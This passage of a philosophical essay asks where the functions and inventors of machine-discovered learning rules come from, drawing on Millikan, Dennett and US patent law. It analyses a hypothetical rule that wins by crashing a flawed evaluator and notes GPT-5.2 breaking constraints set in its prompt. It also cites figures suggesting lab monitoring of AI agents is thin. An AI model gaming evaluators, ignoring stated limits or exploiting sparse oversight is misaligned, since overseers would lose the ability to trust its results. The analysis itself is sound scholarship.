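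Sober also raises a more basic objection, that selection only eliminates. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, illustrates this with an animal that inherits a useful trait from its mother. Mutation and inheritance explain why the animal has the trait, and the animal would have it even if its uncle, who lacked it, had survived. Neander replied that selection does help explain traits when it is cumulative, meaning that changes build up over generations.

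Computer searches support her reply. Picking the best of 24 random architectures is not cumulative, and the winner would have been the same network if nobody had compared it with the others. In AutoML-Zero, evolution succeeded where random search failed, because later changes built on the survivors of early rounds. Cumulative selection therefore helps to explain why the winning program exists.

### A purpose inherited from the producer

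Millikan's theory has a second kind of function, called a derived function, for new things. A chameleon on an unusual surface may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. No ancestor survived thanks to that pattern, so it has no selected function of its own. But the mechanism that arranges the pigment has the selected function of making the skin match whatever is underneath, so the pattern has the derived function of matching this particular surface. In general, an item has the derived function F if its producer has the function of bringing F about and normally does so by producing items like it.

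On this theory, artifacts get their functions from the intentions of their makers. A search is also an artifact. If a team built it to produce rules that train models well, each rule it produces inherits the function of training models well, even before anyone uses it. The theory can therefore count a useless rule as a failed optimizer, while such failures cause trouble for Preston's view.

A derived function is only as specific as its producer's job. The DiscoRL team built a search for rules that train agents to earn reward, so the whole rule inherits that purpose. The team's purpose did not include tracking entropy, so if one of the predictions has that specific job, the job must come from what happened during the search.

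### Dennett's robot

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that human purposes come from selection too. His topic is intentionality, which he explains as "aboutness" in the Philosophy Now interview *Minds and Machines*. The term does not refer to intending. A map of Dublin, for example, is about the layout of the city's streets. Many people think the map's aboutness is derived, since it depends on the people who make and read maps, while the aboutness of a thought is original.

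In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Dennett attacks this distinction with a thought experiment that he retells in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie frozen in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for centuries, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. You could install it somewhere with sunlight and water, but then it couldn't move if someone wanted to build a freeway there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can find energy and get out of danger.

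You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people have had the same idea, and their robots compete with yours, so yours also has to work out when to cooperate and which robots to trust. Over the centuries it takes on goals you could not have predicted. Some of its projects may last a hundred years, and some may be bad for you. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission for a different one, but all its preferences still descend from the ones you gave it.

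The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The robot exists to keep its owner alive, and its later goals descend from the owner's.
2. Suppose that a thing made to serve someone else's ends can only ever have derived purposes, however independent it becomes. Dennett calls this "client centrism".
3. Then the robot's purposes are only derived, including those that harm its owner.
4. Human beings are survival machines too, because the process that built them favoured whatever helped their genes to spread.
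5. By the same principle, human purposes are only derived.
6. But human purposes are real. So a purpose can be both derived and real, and a complex enough robot could have real purposes of its own.

John Searle and Jerry Fodor would not accept the fifth step. In the chapter's 1990 printing, Dennett recalls proposing a case to Fodor, a vending machine that accepts a worthless slug as a coin. Fodor called the case irrelevant, saying Searle was right that artifacts have only derived intentionality. Searle holds that human thoughts have intrinsic meaning, and that functions exist only where someone assigns them based on something they value. Natural selection values nothing, so on this view it has no purposes to pass on.

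Dennett replies by imagining the vending machine moved to Panama. It was built for US quarters, but it also accepts Panamanian coins minted between 1966 and 1984, which have the same weight and size. In the United States, accepting one of these coins is a mistake. If a Panamanian company installs the machine because it can detect them, accepting them becomes correct and accepting a US quarter becomes the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but its designers' intentions no longer determine what counts as a mistake. The new owners may never form an intention either, and may just get into the habit of relying on the machine. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only makers can give an artifact its function. It is weaker against Searle's broader claim, because the new owners still have minds and want payment for the drinks.

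Fodor also thinks that selection leaves functions too indeterminate. A frog that snaps at flies will snap at any small dark thing that moves past it, so its evolutionary history may not settle whether its eye is supposed to detect flies or small dark moving things. In *Against Darwinism*, he sees a general tension between Darwinism and theories that distinguish between descriptions that fit the same things. Dennett imagines moving the frogs to a zoo where keepers launch food pellets past them. If the frogs that are better at catching pellets leave more offspring, their descendants' eyes will eventually be for detecting pellets, though there is no exact moment when this becomes true. Dennett thinks that where the history doesn't settle what an eye is for, there is nothing more to know.

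Millikan agrees with Dennett that selection confers functions but objects to his talk of what "Mother Nature" had in mind, because nature has nothing like beliefs and does not represent its purposes anywhere. Biologists can work out what an eye was selected for without pretending otherwise. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett concedes to other critics that selection only filters what turns up and has no foresight. But he thinks selection differs from engineers only in degree, because some engineers are so bound by habit that they find a good solution only if it happens to occur to them. The difference looks like more than one of degree, though, because even a dull engineer has some idea of what the device is for, while mutation and filtering involve no such idea.

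In his *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett was surprised that philosophers dismissed the claim that people are survival machines for their genes, since the underlying biology is uncontroversial. He is right about the biology, but Nanay points out that it doesn't follow that human purposes are derived. A shirt may be white partly because its owner avoided spilling coffee on it, but nobody would say its colour is derived from the owner's care.

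Nanay also argues that explaining function by selection is circular in a way that explaining it by design is not. A corkscrew's function follows directly from what its designer made it to do. A person's heart has its function because selection favoured earlier hearts, but this requires them all to be the same kind of organ, and biologists usually classify organs by function. Classifying them by descent instead groups an eagle's wing with the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. This is less of a problem for evolved code, because software copies a line exactly and anyone with the records of a search can trace it, at least until a mutation gives it a different role.

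Dennett's argument works well against people who think that nothing made for another's ends can have purposes of its own. It doesn't show that the maker had purposes. The robot in his argument also makes plans and revises them, which an optimizer such as Lion does not.

### With or without the designer

Dennett recommends predicting what a complicated thing will do by assuming that it works as designed, which he calls the design stance. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) separates two ways of doing this. In the intentional designer stance, one assumes that an agent designed the thing and uses that agent's goals and beliefs to predict what the thing will do. In the teleological design stance, one assumes only that the thing has a purpose and that its parts serve it. The person making the prediction supplies the purpose and the functions.

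What an object is good for can differ from what its designer intended. Some Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and would work as batteries, so someone who considers only what they are good for may conclude that they produced electricity. But if their makers believed that these metals protected sacred scrolls against divine terror, the vessels may have been scroll containers. In other cases the designer is irrelevant. After a gas explosion, investigators may find that the spark from a light switch functioned as a detonator, without supposing that anyone designed it to do so.

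Both stances are useful for a discovered rule. Knowing why the DiscoRL team withheld the screen from the meta-network helps predict where the rule will work. The team's beliefs are little help with the unassigned predictions, so one has to ask what an agent could usefully predict. But a plausible use may have nothing to do with why a feature is there, as with the vessels. The dip in DiscoPOP's loss, for instance, may be useful but seems to come from a coding mistake.

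A successful teleological reading doesn't establish a selected function either. The switch did function as a detonator, but nobody had kept it for that purpose. Vermaas and colleagues acknowledge that things people select without making or modifying don't fit neatly into either stance, and suggest that these might need an "intentional selector stance". That stance would suit a team that picks one rule from the results of a search and uses it unchanged.

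### Two identical rules

Suppose a researcher and a search produce the same code for a learning rule. At each step, the rule moves every parameter by a fixed amount, in a direction given by the sign of a running average of gradients. The researcher, who trains models across many machines, took the sign so that each machine could send one bit per parameter instead of 32. The search scored candidate rules on accuracy and kept the sign because models trained with it were more accurate on new data.

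Now suppose a software update makes every machine send the sign as a 32-bit number. The two files still behave identically, but only the researcher's sign step has stopped doing its job. Suppose someone then repairs the software, and both rules run on data for which taking the sign lowers accuracy. The files again behave identically, but now the search's sign step fails to do what it was selected for, while the researcher's does its job.

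Identical files could differ in what counts as a failure, just as the vending machine's mistakes were different in Panama though it was physically the same in both countries. A thing's history also affects what people can reasonably expect of it. Millikan imagines seeing only a small part of a sheet of paper, where the marks look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. It would be reasonable to expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if someone had made it as a map. Likewise, someone who has tested a rule on three tasks has more reason to expect it to work on a fourth if a search selected it on hundreds of similar tasks than if its code came together by chance.

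The difference between the two rules may not last. MosaicML chose Lion because it made training more stable. If people keep using and copying a rule for that reason, stabilising training becomes one of its functions, whatever the search selected it for. Millikan expects such changes to be gradual in biology, with selection often favouring a trait for its old and new functions at once.

### A rule that wins by crashing

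A learning rule could win because of a flaw in its evaluator, as the program that dropped 99 transactions did. Suppose an evaluator records a loss of 0 whenever it can't compute the real one, and a mutation makes a rule multiply every parameter by 10 at each step. After 39 steps, a parameter that started at 1 is too large for the usual 32-bit format. The evaluator can't compute the loss, so it records 0, and the rule beats every candidate that trains a model.

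Millikan's treatment of the frog suggests that the selected function of the multiplication in the crashing rule is to make the numbers overflow. She denies that the frog's eye is for detecting dark specks, because specks as such played no part in getting frogs to the next generation, whereas food did. An ordinary rule gets a low recorded loss because its model has learned something, but the crashing rule got one because the numbers overflowed, and learning played no part. One could also say that the multiplication is for getting a good score, but that answer is less specific, since it would give the same function to every component the search selected.

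Suppose someone runs the rule for 100 steps in a 64-bit format, which can hold the parameter until step 309. Nothing overflows, so the evaluator records the model's true loss, which is terrible. Judged by its selected function, the multiplication has now malfunctioned for the first time, although the rule's designers would say it was broken all along.

Millikan's notion of derived functions makes the designers' purpose relevant again. The team built the search to find rules that train models well, so the crashing rule seems to inherit that function and fail at it. On a stricter reading of her definition, the rule doesn't inherit the function, because producing rules of this kind isn't how a search normally gets models trained. In that case the search has malfunctioned and produced a faulty rule. This reading is closer to how engineers would react, since they would repair the evaluator before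 looking at the rule.

| Source of the function | Researcher's sign step malfunctions | Search's sign step malfunctions | Crashing rule malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's intention | When a sign takes more than one bit | Never by itself, since nobody had an intention about it | From the start |
| Selection history | Not applicable until people keep or copy the rule for some effect | When it makes models less accurate | When nothing overflows |
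| Inheritance from the producer | When a sign takes more than one bit | Never by itself, though the whole rule can fail to train models well | From the start, unless only the search has failed |
| What it can do at present | Never, since it has no function that it can't perform | Never | Never |
| The reader's own purpose (teleological design stance) | When it fails that purpose | When it fails that purpose | When it fails that purpose |

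When the designers' purpose and the selected function conflict, both still apply. The designers' purpose is the standard for deciding whether to keep the rule, while the selected function helps explain why the component is there and predict what it will do in similar conditions. For example, if an outer loop keeps copying the most accurate recommender, and that recommender became the most accurate by changing its readers, then changing readers may be its function, even though its owners wanted the opposite.

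Selection alone can also favor conflicting functions. Millikan's example is the peacock's tail, a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. Lion was selected first by the search and then by a team that also cared about simplicity and memory. A rule selected in both ways can be a compromise too, and may be worse at either job than a rule selected for that job alone.

### Functions and goals

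A search can give a component a function without having a goal itself, as natural selection did with the porcupine's spines. The same is true of an outer loop, even though its code contains an explicit score. The program compares two numbers and copies the better candidate without wanting anything, unlike a breeder who wants faster horses. In *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, Brey (2008) calls biological evolution blind because neither its variation nor its selection depends on foresight, and contrasts it with the historian George Basalla's account of technology, in which people choose what to reproduce, as breeders do. An evolutionary search for learning rules falls between the two, since its mutations are blind but people chose the score in advance.

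A better sign of a goal is flexibility in reaching it. Millikan notes that tortoises have outlasted nearly every other large animal by growing shells and pulling in their heads, without being very smart. She says real rationality involves responding to the same immediate situation in different useful ways, depending on the wider context. Simple mutation and selection do little of this, since the program keeps flipping one bit in a hundred even if progress stops. A language model that reads the earlier scores and switches to a different idea comes closer, at least for a single proposal.

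Lion, a rule found by search, does the same thing with a gradient and a running average whatever the model is for, so it has functions but no goal. Disco103's memory seems to store information about the size of rewards, so the same reward can lead to different targets depending on what came before. This brings it slightly closer to Millikan's standard, but only about as close as a thermostat that adjusts itself to the season. The agents that Disco103 trains are better candidates for having goals, since an agent in a game may find another way to score when something blocks the first. They are more like Dennett's robot than the rule is, although most of them only pursue points in a single game.

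## Whether a human intention always stands at the top

The people who wrote an outer loop's score had an intention, even though the loop itself has none when it copies the better of two rules. This suggests that displacing the designer's intention does no harm, because a person still decides what counts as success.

1. Every search needs a score to judge what it finds.
2. If another search produced that score, then that search needed a score too, and so on up to a score that a person wrote.
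3. That person wrote the highest score to express what they wanted.
4. Each search below keeps what does well on the highest score, either directly or through the scores in between.
5. So a human intention governs whatever comes out, and it makes no real difference that nobody intended the details.

Recent systems make the premises less certain by letting language models produce more of the search. The conclusion has a separate problem, since a score can stand at the top of the whole process and still determine very little of the result.

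### Searches that rewrite their own strategy

In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the programs, but people designed the fixed strategy for choosing which earlier programs the model sees. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write that strategy too.

At every step, an EvoX strategy determines which earlier program the model should modify, which others it should see as inspiration, and whether to ask for a small refinement, a redesign or any change at all. The search starts with random choices. After a window of W steps, a tenth of the budget in the experiments, the program scores the strategy:

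J = (best score at the end − best score at the start) × log(1 + best score at the start) / √W

If the best score has barely moved, GPT-5 writes a new strategy. It works from an earlier strategy that did well and a summary of the current programs, including how widely their scores vary and how long ago the last real improvement came. The programs found so far stay in the database.

One task was to write a filter for a noisy signal, with a score that combined smoothness, low lag and two other aims. The search soon stalled when it chose at random, and also when it only refined the best program. At step 40 it switched to pairing programs with complementary strengths, such as a smooth but slow filter with a faster one. This led to the largest gain in score, 0.119, and two later strategies added 0.056 and 0.022. The final score was 34.1% higher than that of a search that kept choosing at random.

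EvoX beat the other open systems on most of the 196 tasks the team tested it on. On 172 programming problems its median score was 75.5 out of 100, compared with 56.2 for the best of the others. The results on mathematics and computer systems come from only three runs per model, and in Oved and colleagues' comparison EvoX's rank depended heavily on the number of runs.

EvoX automates part of the search that people used to design, but it fits the second premise well. People wrote the evaluator and the formula for J, and neither changes during a run. It fits the fourth premise less well, because J is only a proxy for what the team wanted, which was the best program at the end. A strategy that makes a later breakthrough possible gets no credit for it if the breakthrough comes after the strategy's window.

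J's weighting also depends on a task's units, which presumably nobody intended. The logarithm is there to reward late gains, which are usually harder, so a gain of 0.1 counts 2.6 times as much from a starting score of 0.6 as from 0.2. But if a task's scores run into the thousands, this preference nearly vanishes, and a gain from 4,300 counts only 6% more than the same gain from 2,700.

*AgentDiscover* (2026) calls it ironic that systems meant to surpass human design rely on a search procedure that people designed. It lets a coding agent direct the search instead, running experiments and writing its own tools. When that agent finishes, a new one with an empty memory takes over the tools and the record of earlier attempts. A separate server still scores every candidate. *EvoDuet* (2026) evolves web queries alongside solutions but judges both by a single task objective. It also lists several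 other systems that adapt their own search.

### An optimizer rewritten during training

*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes OPAL, a system in which a coding agent watches one training run and rewrites the optimizer's code while the run continues. The agent can give each group of parameters its own update rule, make up a schedule, or respond to a sudden rise in the loss. OPAL has no outer loop that compares finished runs, and it carries nothing over from one run to the next.

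They had in mind a student with a new dataset and enough computing time for one serious attempt, so the fair comparison is with ready-made recipes that the student could use. In the tests, which used Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, OPAL trained an image generator to an FID of 1.83, while the official recipe reached 2.18. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. On a second image generator, OPAL reached 3.19 and the official recipe 3.39.

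For language, the team started with a 162-million-parameter model that has many well-tuned recipes, then either switched the text to Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz or cut the batch size to a quarter. OPAL matched or beat the best of five established recipes each time.

A test on Amharic shows the limits better. The official recipe ended at 83.48 bits per sentence (lower is better), and OPAL, starting from that recipe, ended at 81.11. The same fixed recipe with a tuned learning rate reached 80.89. Searching over one number, as in the step-size example, gained slightly more than letting an agent rewrite the whole optimizer, although it took several training runs instead of one. Starting from the tuned recipe, OPAL reached 80.73. Most of these results are single runs, so the last 0.16 gain could be luck.

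OPAL casts doubt on the first premise because it does not rank finished rules by score. The agent sees the loss but must judge for itself whether a spike warrants new code. The premise holds only if "score" can also mean an aim that an agent interprets as it works.

OPAL also gives people less opportunity to endorse an optimizer before it is used. People could study Lion before deciding whether to train anything with it. An optimizer that OPAL writes during a run has already changed the model by the time anyone reads the code, though people can still decide whether to keep the model.

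### When the score is produced too

Testing a candidate can take days, for example when someone has to wear out a real battery cell to test a way of charging it. A faster substitute score would help, but a search tends to exploit its errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, demonstrate this with a fluorescent protein. They trained a predictor on variants close to the natural protein and used it to guide a search. As the search moved further from that protein, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

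In Janus, a language model writes substitute evaluators as programs, and these evolve alongside the candidates. Janus ranks each evaluator mainly by whether its top picks include the candidates that really did best. On five design problems, Janus needed 59.1% fewer real evaluations on average to get 99% of the improvement that an ordinary search achieved. The evaluators only decide which candidates to test next. A candidate joins the population after it passes the real evaluation, which in these experiments was a simulation that people had chosen.

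Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, let language models change the objectives themselves. In their system, SAGA, a planner proposes new objectives and another module turns them into scoring functions. An optimizer then searches for candidates that score well, and an analyzer looks for their flaws. Scientists can join in the planning, comment only on the analysis, or let the system run on its own.

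In one project, the scientists asked for molecules that would kill *E. coli*, would not be toxic and would not reuse the structures of known antibiotics. With only these aims, the optimizer found molecules with high predicted activity that made poor drugs. In autopilot mode, the analyzer flagged that many of the top candidates contained chemical groups that the body breaks down easily. The planner then added a filter for drug-likeness and a score for metabolic stability, which experts later confirmed was correct.

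The team made 28 of SAGA's molecules. Four of them stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a compound that opens up the bacteria's outer membrane, and one of those four did little harm to human cells.

| System | What the system produces | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | Programs and the search strategy | The evaluator and the formula for scoring strategies |
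| *AgentDiscover* | Programs, tools and the search procedure | The problem and its score |
| OPAL | The optimizer's code, during the run | The model, the data and the starting recipe |
| Janus | Programs and cheap evaluators | The real evaluator and the formula for ranking cheap ones |
| SAGA on autopilot | Candidates, objectives and scoring functions | The primary goals and the final tests |

People still supply something important in every row, so the second premise is roughly right. In SAGA, however, they supply a request at the top, and the system has to work out how to measure it. The request is closer to an architect's brief than to a meta-objective.

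The third premise is weaker than it looks, even for ordinary searches. The team behind DiscoPOP scored its candidates on MT-Bench, an existing test of conversation. Whoever wrote that test wanted to compare chatbots and had no plans for a new loss function. The relevant intention belonged to the people who adopted the test, and they may have chosen it partly because it was available. As more levels separate a person from the product, that person becomes more like the great-grandparents of Juvshik's carpenter, whose intentions explain nothing about the chairs.

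### How much a score can settle

Even if all the premises held, the conclusion would follow only if a score determined most of what matters about a rule. Suppose one rule in a thousand does well enough to satisfy the people running a search. Narrowing a thousand rules down to one takes about ten halvings, so the score determines about ten bits of the rule's description. If the rule is a 250-character program with eight bits per character, its full description has 2,000 bits. The search space, the search method and chance have to determine the other 1,990.

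This overstates the gap, because most strings of characters aren't working programs and many programs differ only in the names of their variables. But even if only 200 bits affect what the rule does, the score settles just a twentieth of them. People can settle more by demanding better performance, but each further bit requires a standard that rules out half of the remaining candidates. To settle all 200, they would need a standard that only one rule in about 10⁶⁰ could meet.

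A short objective sometimes determines the result completely. In the step-size example, "the lowest loss after one step" fixed the answer at exactly 0.5. But large searches rarely find the single best rule, and people accept one that is good enough when many others would have done. Even when an objective does pick out one result, it can do so without anyone intending that result's features. "The tallest person in Peru" describes one person, but someone who wants to meet that person may have no view about whether they should be a dentist.

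The count of unsettled bits doesn't measure their importance. Most could be trivial, such as the order of two steps that don't affect each other. But a single bit could determine whether a recommender only predicts its readers or also changes them, and two recommenders that differ in this way might be equally accurate.

### A commander's order

People often carry out long undertakings on short orders, which is a good reply to the bit count. Suppose a commander tells a unit to clear a bridge by dawn. The order leaves out almost everything that happens that night, including which ditch the soldiers crawl along, but if the unit succeeds, it has carried out the commander's intention.

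This works because the soldiers know much more than what is in the order. They know the army has to cross the bridge in the morning, so they won't clear it by blowing it up. They know from training which methods the commander would forbid, they can ask if they are unsure, and they would report back if they found the river had dried up. A program scored only on whether the bridge is free of enemy soldiers at dawn would get full marks for destroying it.

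Language models have some of this understanding, but one can't count on it. SAGA added metabolic stability although the scientists hadn't asked for it, as a good subordinate might. GPT-5.2, however, wrote a reinforcement learning rule that used two methods the opening prompt had ruled out.

If a short instruction works because of shared understanding, SAGA may follow its users' intentions more closely than a search with a fixed score, even though its users wrote less of the score. Setting the top-level score themselves doesn't give people control over what that score leaves out.

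However, a model's understanding of what people want comes from its training, so it depends partly on a learning rule. GPT-4 has already written one such rule, DiscoPOP, whose loss curve has a dip that nobody seems to have intended. If models write the rules that train their successors, a rule could score well and still weaken the shared understanding that short instructions rely on.

### What laboratories have handed over

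Two leading AI companies have published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on these measurements, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

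"Led" means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each one was, so the figure depends on the judgement of the company's own models.

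*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running models after training). In an earlier post, also titled *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

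These figures show that people at both companies increasingly supervise research that AI carries out. They don't show how many learning rules AI has designed, because work such as checking a training run leaves the rule unchanged. Supervising a search is different from designing what it finds. A thesis supervisor can approve the topic, send back drafts and insist on a high standard without having thought of any argument in the thesis. If asked Anscombe's "Why?", the supervisor can explain why the thesis passed, but may have to ask the student why the third chapter begins with a counterexample.

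Supervision can also be thin. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent actions in August. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. These systems monitor for dangerous behaviour, so the figures don't measure how carefully people review designs. But someone who relies on these systems to check that agents are behaving well wouldn't learn from them why an optimizer contains a particular term.

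The bit count also applies to supervisors. A supervisor who approves half of the rules they review, judging only by results, determines one more bit of the approved rule. Supervisors design part of the rule when they ask what a term does, remove it and measure the difference, as Li and colleagues did with their game-playing algorithm. This takes much longer than approving a good score, and the time is spent on a rule that already works.

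## Who invented the rule and who answers for it

A supervisor can approve a rule because it works, without asking who designed it, but a US patent must name its inventors, and naming the wrong ones can make it invalid. When a machine does harm, people similarly ask who, if anyone, was at fault. The inventor and the person at fault can be different people, because someone who contributed too little to a rule's contents to have invented it may still be to blame for its effects.

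### The test of conception

In US patent law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, meaning they formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the inventor must have a particular solution to the problem, not just a general goal or research plan. The idea must be clear enough for someone of ordinary skill to carry it out without extensive research.

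Every patent contains claims, numbered statements of what it covers, and the inventors of a claim must have had all its features in mind. As with Anscombe's descriptions of an action, the same person can therefore count as the inventor of a thing under a broad description but not under a detailed one.

Under US patent law, inventors can conceive an invention without knowing that it will work. USPTO's *Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)*, a chapter of the Office's manual for examiners, cites a 1994 case about the AIDS drug AZT. A draft patent application that set out doses and ways of giving the drug was evidence of conception, whether or not the inventors believed the treatment would work. Later experiments only tested whether it worked. An outer loop also tests its candidates, but unlike those experiments, it determines what they contain.

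### A machine as inventor

Stephen Thaler applied for patents on two inventions and listed DABUS, an AI system, as the only inventor. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, upheld the Patent Office's refusal because an inventor must be a natural person (Justia, *Thaler v. Vidal*, 2022). The law firm Foley & Lardner (2022) noted that the court relied on the word "individual" in the Patent Act and did not discuss conception. The ruling therefore excludes machines as inventors but does not settle how much a person using one must contribute.

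The US Patent Office has changed how it decides whether a person who used AI counts as the inventor. Under its 2024 guidance in the Federal Register, a person working alone with AI had to contribute significantly to the invention, judged by a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. The Office withdrew that guidance in November 2025, reasoning that the test compares people with each other and an AI system isn't a person. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, even when it supplies ideas, and asks only whether the person conceived the invention.

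Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law has not changed and that the Office is just telling examiners to be more willing to grant patents. Examiners also presume that the people named on an application are its inventors, so many doubtful cases will probably surface only when someone challenges a patent in court. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on a US law firm's alert, states that the Office's approach does not bind judges and that they had not ruled on it as of November 2026.

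Germany's Federal Court of Justice was more accommodating when it ruled on one of Thaler's applications in June 2024. It too required a human inventor, but it let Thaler name himself and add that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. In the United States, that addition would count against him because it suggests that the idea did not form in his mind.

### Two teams and one rule

Suppose one team writes a meta-objective and a search space, and the search returns a program like the one that became Lion. The team passes the program on unread. A second team simplifies it, tests it and works out what each line does. Both want a patent on the resulting three-line rule. (Whether anyone can patent a mathematical procedure is a separate problem.)

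The search team probably didn't invent the rule, though it may well have invented a way of searching. In 1991 the Federal Circuit held that people who can define a gene only by its main biological property have not conceived it. Conception requires being able to envision the gene's detailed makeup and having a way to obtain it. "The rule with the lowest loss" similarly defines a rule only by its performance. In 2001 the court held that an inventor who only hoped that altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size had not conceived those particles.

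The 1993 ruling in *Fiers v. Revel* is the closest case to that of a rule found by search. Under that ruling, someone who knows a process for making a substance but not its structure has at most conceived the substance "claimed as a process". By analogy, the search team could at most claim the rule as whatever its search produces, which is very close to a displaced design intention.

The search team would have a stronger claim to inventorship if it had deliberately built a feature into the search space. The 2024 guidance accepted that people who design or train an AI system to elicit a particular solution might be inventors. Lu and colleagues, for instance, gave their drift network a structure that guaranteed certain conditions whatever the search did, so those conditions were their idea.

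The second team can appeal to a doctrine about accidental discoveries. Conception requires recognizing the invention at the time, so someone who makes something without noticing it has not yet invented it. In *Silvestri v. Grant* (1974), which concerned a new form of the antibiotic ampicillin, the court held that an unnoticed accident does not defeat the patent of whoever recognizes the invention first. In another case, the maker of a new form of a catalyst could not backdate its conception because nobody had recognized the form when it first appeared. Endorsing a rule later likewise does not backdate its conception.

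In some unpredictable parts of chemistry and biology, an invention is not conceived until the experiment succeeds. A new plant variety, for example, counts as conceived once someone has grown it and recognized it as new. The second team could argue that it conceived the rule when it read the program and saw what the program did. The team would not have to know precisely why the rule works, because a 1972 ruling does not require this of inventors. Lion's developers could therefore have invented Lion without knowing that it bounds the parameters.

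But under the 2024 guidance, someone who merely recognized an AI system's output as an invention was not necessarily an inventor, especially if the output's use was obvious to people in the field. An applicant for a plant patent must have contributed to creating the plant as well as noticed that it was special. The second team's strongest evidence is therefore the changes it made, such as merging two running averages into one, because a person had that idea.

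The search team can't simply claim credit for the second team's insight. In *Cooper v. Goldfarb* (2001), Cooper sent Goldfarb samples of a material for artificial blood vessels without knowing that the length of its fibrils mattered. Goldfarb measured the fibrils, and the court refused to credit Cooper with the result, partly because Cooper had never asked about them. If the two teams had worked together, they might both be inventors. Often the two teams are the same people, and their claim to the rule then depends mostly on the reading and editing they did after the search.

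It is less clear whether anyone conceived a learned optimizer that nobody can read. A chemist can conceive a compound by knowing its structure and how to make it, without knowing how it acts in the body. The optimizer's makers can print every weight, and that printout of hundreds of thousands of numbers may be as exact as a chemical formula, but it is hardly an idea in anyone's mind.

### When nobody can be named

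A Federal Circuit ruling in April 2026 made the search team's problem more serious. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports that Fortress Iron, which sells fences and railings, lost its patents because it had left out a Chinese inventor. The court held that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if the owner can't correct the error. In *Who Invented That?* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that this could affect inventions made with AI, since the owner can't add an AI system as an inventor even if it made a patentable contribution.

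IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes AI-assisted projects whose records show plenty of human activity but not who conceived the invention. Work on an algorithm like VAD-CFR, which a language model assembled from many separate edits, could easily leave such records. According to 商傳媒, a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent, so the alert it reports on advises companies to keep their prompts. A request to find genes that meet stated conditions in particular patients' data is better evidence of human conception than a request for any possible cancer treatment. If the request was vague, the company has to show that people later did creative selection or testing.

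### Matthias's argument

People often answer for things they didn't invent, as a restaurant does when it serves a bad oyster. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that this stops being fair when a machine learns. On Matthias's account, a responsible person is someone who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or whom others may rightly praise or resent, and in both cases she must have had control.

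With ordinary products, the instructions determine who is responsible. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Suppose an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the settings the elevator had reached.

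1. People are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. As programmers move from writing code to training networks and evolving programs, they know less about what the finished program contains.
3. The machine's surroundings go on shaping its behaviour after it leaves the factory.
4. To adapt, it has to learn while in use, so some mistakes are part of how it works.
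5. People often can't supervise it, because it is too fast, knows more than they do or would be too expensive to watch.
6. So for some of its actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
7. Society is unwilling to give such machines up, so the gap will remain.

The third and fourth premises don't fit every system. A model that has stopped learning no longer changes in use, and people can test it before release. The fifth is strongest where a machine replaces an expert. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. The program would be unnecessary if an expert had to check every diagnosis.

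The first premise is too strong if it requires knowing exactly what will happen. Matthias dismisses a statistical forecast, such as 97% of elevators running within 1% of their best performance, because it guarantees nothing about a particular elevator. But a company that knows 3% of its ladders will collapse can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which ones.

### Whether a search adds another gap

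Matthias thought that searching for a program made the problem worse. The designer of a neural network still chooses its architecture, and the user of a genetic algorithm chooses the symbols it works with. He thought genetic programming, which evolves whole programs, introduced "an additional layer of machine-generated code" that took away even this minimal control. That is too strong, because AutoML-Zero's team still chose the operations and the tasks, and an evolved program such as Lion can be much easier to read than a network.

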